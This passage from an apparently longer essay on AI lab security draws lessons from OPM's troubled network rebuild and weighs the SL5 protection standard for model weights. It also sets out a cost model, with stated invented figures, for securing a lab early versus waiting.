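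By May 2016 OPM was spending about $25 million a year to maintain the new network while still running the old one. In *Second Interim Status Report*, Vint (2016), by then the acting inspector general, found that only 20% to 25% of the budget for the next four years would go to modernising and moving systems. Most of the rest would go to keeping two networks working and secure. Vint warned that maintenance could eventually take up the whole budget, leaving OPM with two badly protected networks indefinitely.

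That month the contractor building the Shell suddenly went out of business. OPM abandoned the project and shut both of the new data centres, according to the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *U.S. Office of Personnel Management’s Fiscal Year 2017 IT Modernization Expenditure Plan* (2018). OPM had bought security tools for the Shell and installed many of them on its old network, so the money wasn't entirely wasted.

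An AI lab should find the move easier than OPM did, because many of OPM's most important programs ran on old mainframes and needed rewriting, and the agency had six heads of IT in under three years. But OPM struggled with steps five and six of the rebuild, and a lab would too. Until the last important system has moved, the lab pays for two networks and the intruder still has access to the old one.

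### Defences that take years to build

A lab that rebuilds its network might want to protect it to SL5 at the same time, but some of the necessary buildings and chips take years to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security staff from AI labs, government specialists and data centre companies. The first draft, dated March 2026, covers only measures that a lab must plan years ahead, because these "cannot be retrofitted on short notice". The last column below gives a rough judgement of how easily a lab could add each measure later.

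| What SL5 requires | Why it takes so long | Adding it late |
|---|---|---|
| Windowless rooms that block radio signals, with double doors that admit one person at a time | Builders need to include the shielding from the start | Possible for small rooms, difficult for a large data centre |
| AI chips that protect the weights even if an intruder controls the server around them | Chip makers must add the features before they finalise the design | Impossible for existing chips |
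| Isolated networks for weights, each inside one facility | Labs may have to change how they train models across several sites | Possible, but disruptive |
| Five levels of staff vetting, with new checks every 13 to 18 months | The lab needs investigators, legal advice and perhaps government help | Possible, but slow |

Nvidia's Blackwell chips can keep their memory private, but they rely on the server's main processor to help enforce this, while SL5 requires the AI chip to do it alone. A lab can't add that ability to chips it already owns at any price, so it has to persuade the manufacturer to include it while engineers are still designing the next chip.

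The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that hosts the group, says that without a special effort labs will probably start automating AI research before they reach SL5. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk given that May, that the work needed to happen within one to two years and was probably about three years late. The task force's later target suggests the work will take longer than she wanted, although she also thought there was still time.

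Harris and Harris, writing in April 2025, make the strongest case against upgrading existing buildings. They write that data centres "probably can't be retrofitted" to resist the most capable states, partly because protection against leaking electrical signals has to be part of the design. A security expert who works with the labs told them that even SL4 would take massive investment and at least 18 months to two years, and that SL5 would almost certainly need new facilities. In December 2026 assessors still placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. This is consistent with the expert's estimate but doesn't test it, because neither company is known to have made that investment.

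Their warning applies to some defences much more than others. They say that simple, cheap additions could block one of the most damaging physical attacks they heard about. They recommend that the government pay for trial retrofits as well as new buildings, though they expect some or all of the trials to fall short of full security. They also suggest starting with a prototype of one to eight AI chips, which testers could attack and engineers could fix before anyone builds a larger one. A lab can evidently make an existing data centre a good deal more secure without reaching SL5.

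Nevo offers a way to prepare without paying the full price of SL5 immediately. His plan has three stages for buildings:

1. The government studies whether a data centre at SL5 is feasible, including whether it could adapt an existing one.
2. It builds small pilot facilities that can run models but not train large ones.
3. If these work, it joins with companies to build full-scale sites, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

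The government would own the large sites, and companies would help run them, as they do at some national laboratories. Nevo's feasibility study treats retrofitting as an open question, while Harris and Harris come close to ruling it out. Nevo is probably right that retrofitting is worth studying, because a study costs very little compared with even one unnecessary building.

The pilot facilities would be especially useful to a lab with an intruder. Nevo wants them to also serve as emergency shelters for models that turn out, after training, to be too important to leave where they are. A lab could move its weights to a network the intruder had never entered, instead of building one during the crisis. The shelter would protect the weights from then on, though it couldn't reverse a theft or clean a tampered model.

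However, SL5 restrictions don't keep intruders out until they are switched on. A lab that ran a shielded data centre under ordinary rules for three years might need a clean rebuild before it could rely on those restrictions, and the rebuild might take longer than the six months the task force allows. A lab could avoid this by leaving the protected part unused until it is needed, but few companies would leave thousands of expensive AI chips idle.

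### When waiting costs more

Whether a lab saves money by securing itself early depends on how likely it is to be broken into if it waits. The figures in this calculation are invented.

A lab can secure itself now for $300 million, or wait two years and pay the same amount. If it waits and earns 10% a year on its money, it has to set aside only 300/1.1², or $248 million, today to have $300 million in two years. Waiting therefore saves $52 million in today's money.

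If the lab finds an intruder at the end of the two years, it also has to rebuild, which costs $350 million. Half of this is for new equipment and outside help, and the other half is from halted work. If the lab's computers cost $5 million a day and stand idle for five weeks, the time Deloitte gives for Maersk's rebuild, the lab loses $175 million. Discounted at 10% a year for two years, the $350 million is worth $289 million today.

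Waiting costs more if the chance of having to pay the $289 million, multiplied by that amount, is greater than the $52 million saved. The two are equal when the chance is 52/289, or 18%. In general, the break-even chance is

p = C((1 + r)ᵗ − 1) / R

where C is the cost of securing the lab, R the cost of the rebuild, r the yearly return and t the number of years the lab waits.

Here p is the added chance of an intrusion from waiting, since a well-defended lab can have an intruder too. The yearly chances of entry used earlier, 20% for a poorly defended lab and 2% for a well-defended one, come to 36% and 4% over two years. The difference is 32 percentage points, well above 18%, so waiting would cost the lab about $41 million more on average if it found every intruder.

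The break-even chance depends a lot on the rate of return. It falls to 9% at a return of 5% a year and rises to 38% at 20%. A young lab that could use the money to buy chips and grow quickly might reasonably choose the higher rate, and might then decide to wait even if it took the threat seriously.

### Adding the thefts that nobody notices

The calculation so far leaves out what an intruder steals, so it counts a loss only if the lab finds the intruder. If the lab would find only 40% of intruders, the break-even chance of an intrusion rises from 18% to 45%, which wrongly implies that a lab with poor detection has less reason to hurry.

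Let L be the average loss from an intrusion during the two years, valued at the end of them, whether or not the lab ever discovers it. If d is the chance of finding the intruder, the break-even chance becomes

p = C((1 + r)ᵗ − 1) / (dR + L)

With the same invented costs and a 40% chance of discovery, it falls quickly as the loss grows:

| Average loss from theft | Waiting costs more if it adds at least this chance of an intrusion |
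|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% |
| $100 million | 26% |
| $200 million | 19% |
| $500 million | 10% |
| $1 billion | 6% |

Nobody knows which row is right. Most stolen methods and weights lose value within a few years, which lowers L, but a rival could gain a great deal from them in the meantime. Much of the harm would also fall on people outside the lab, so a lab that counted only its own losses would wait longer than the public would want.

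The size of C matters as much. $300 million might pay for a serious upgrade, but not for the full-scale sites Nevo has in mind. Postponing a $30 billion project by two years at a 10% discount rate saves $5.2 billion, about 18 times the cost of the rebuild in today's money. Even if an intrusion were certain, avoiding a rebuild wouldn't by itself justify building early. The lab would need a much larger reason, such as the harm from a stolen or sabotaged model, or needing a site in 2029 that takes three years to build. Avoiding a rebuild is a better reason to take cheaper measures early, such as vetting new staff, limiting access and keeping fingerprints of models and data where an intruder can't change them.

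### Reasons to wait

Some early defences will be out of date before they are needed. If the lab in the example had to replace $100 million of its equipment after two years, the break-even chance would rise from 18% to 47%. This risk is serious for AI chips, because the ones that SL5 requires are not yet on sale, and a lab that bought the best available today would have to buy again. Staff vetting and a good list of the lab's machines will last much longer. Waiting can also make the rebuild more expensive, because a growing lab has more to clean each year. If the rebuild cost $700 million instead of $350 million, the break-even chance would fall from 18% to 9%.

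A lab may also be able to avoid most of the clean-up by moving to a new data centre. Leading labs are building new ones anyway, and could make the next one secure from the first day and never connect it to the old network. They could then phase out the old network gradually instead of halting everything to replace it. Leaving theft aside, if this reduced the cost of dealing with an intruder to $100 million, waiting would cost more only if it added at least a 63% chance of an intrusion. This is the best argument for delay, but it depends on the lab keeping the two sites apart. Researchers will want their old code, data and models at the new site, and each transfer could carry over the intruder's changes. The same employees, including any recruited insider, would probably work at both sites.

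If an intruder is already inside, the lab can no longer avoid the rebuild by acting quickly. It will have to pay $650 million, either now or in two years, and waiting saves $113 million in today's money. Securing the lab now is worth the extra cost only if two more years of access would do more harm than that. They might do less if the intruder has already copied an important set of files and has little interest in the rest. But where secrets lose their value quickly, most of what the intruder could usefully steal doesn't exist yet, and the lab can still protect it.

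A lab in this position should also be careful about which work it rushes. OPM's officials told McFarland that the situation was too urgent for some of the usual planning. McFarland agreed that OPM had to secure the old network immediately, but he disagreed with starting to build a new one before OPM knew what would have to move into it.
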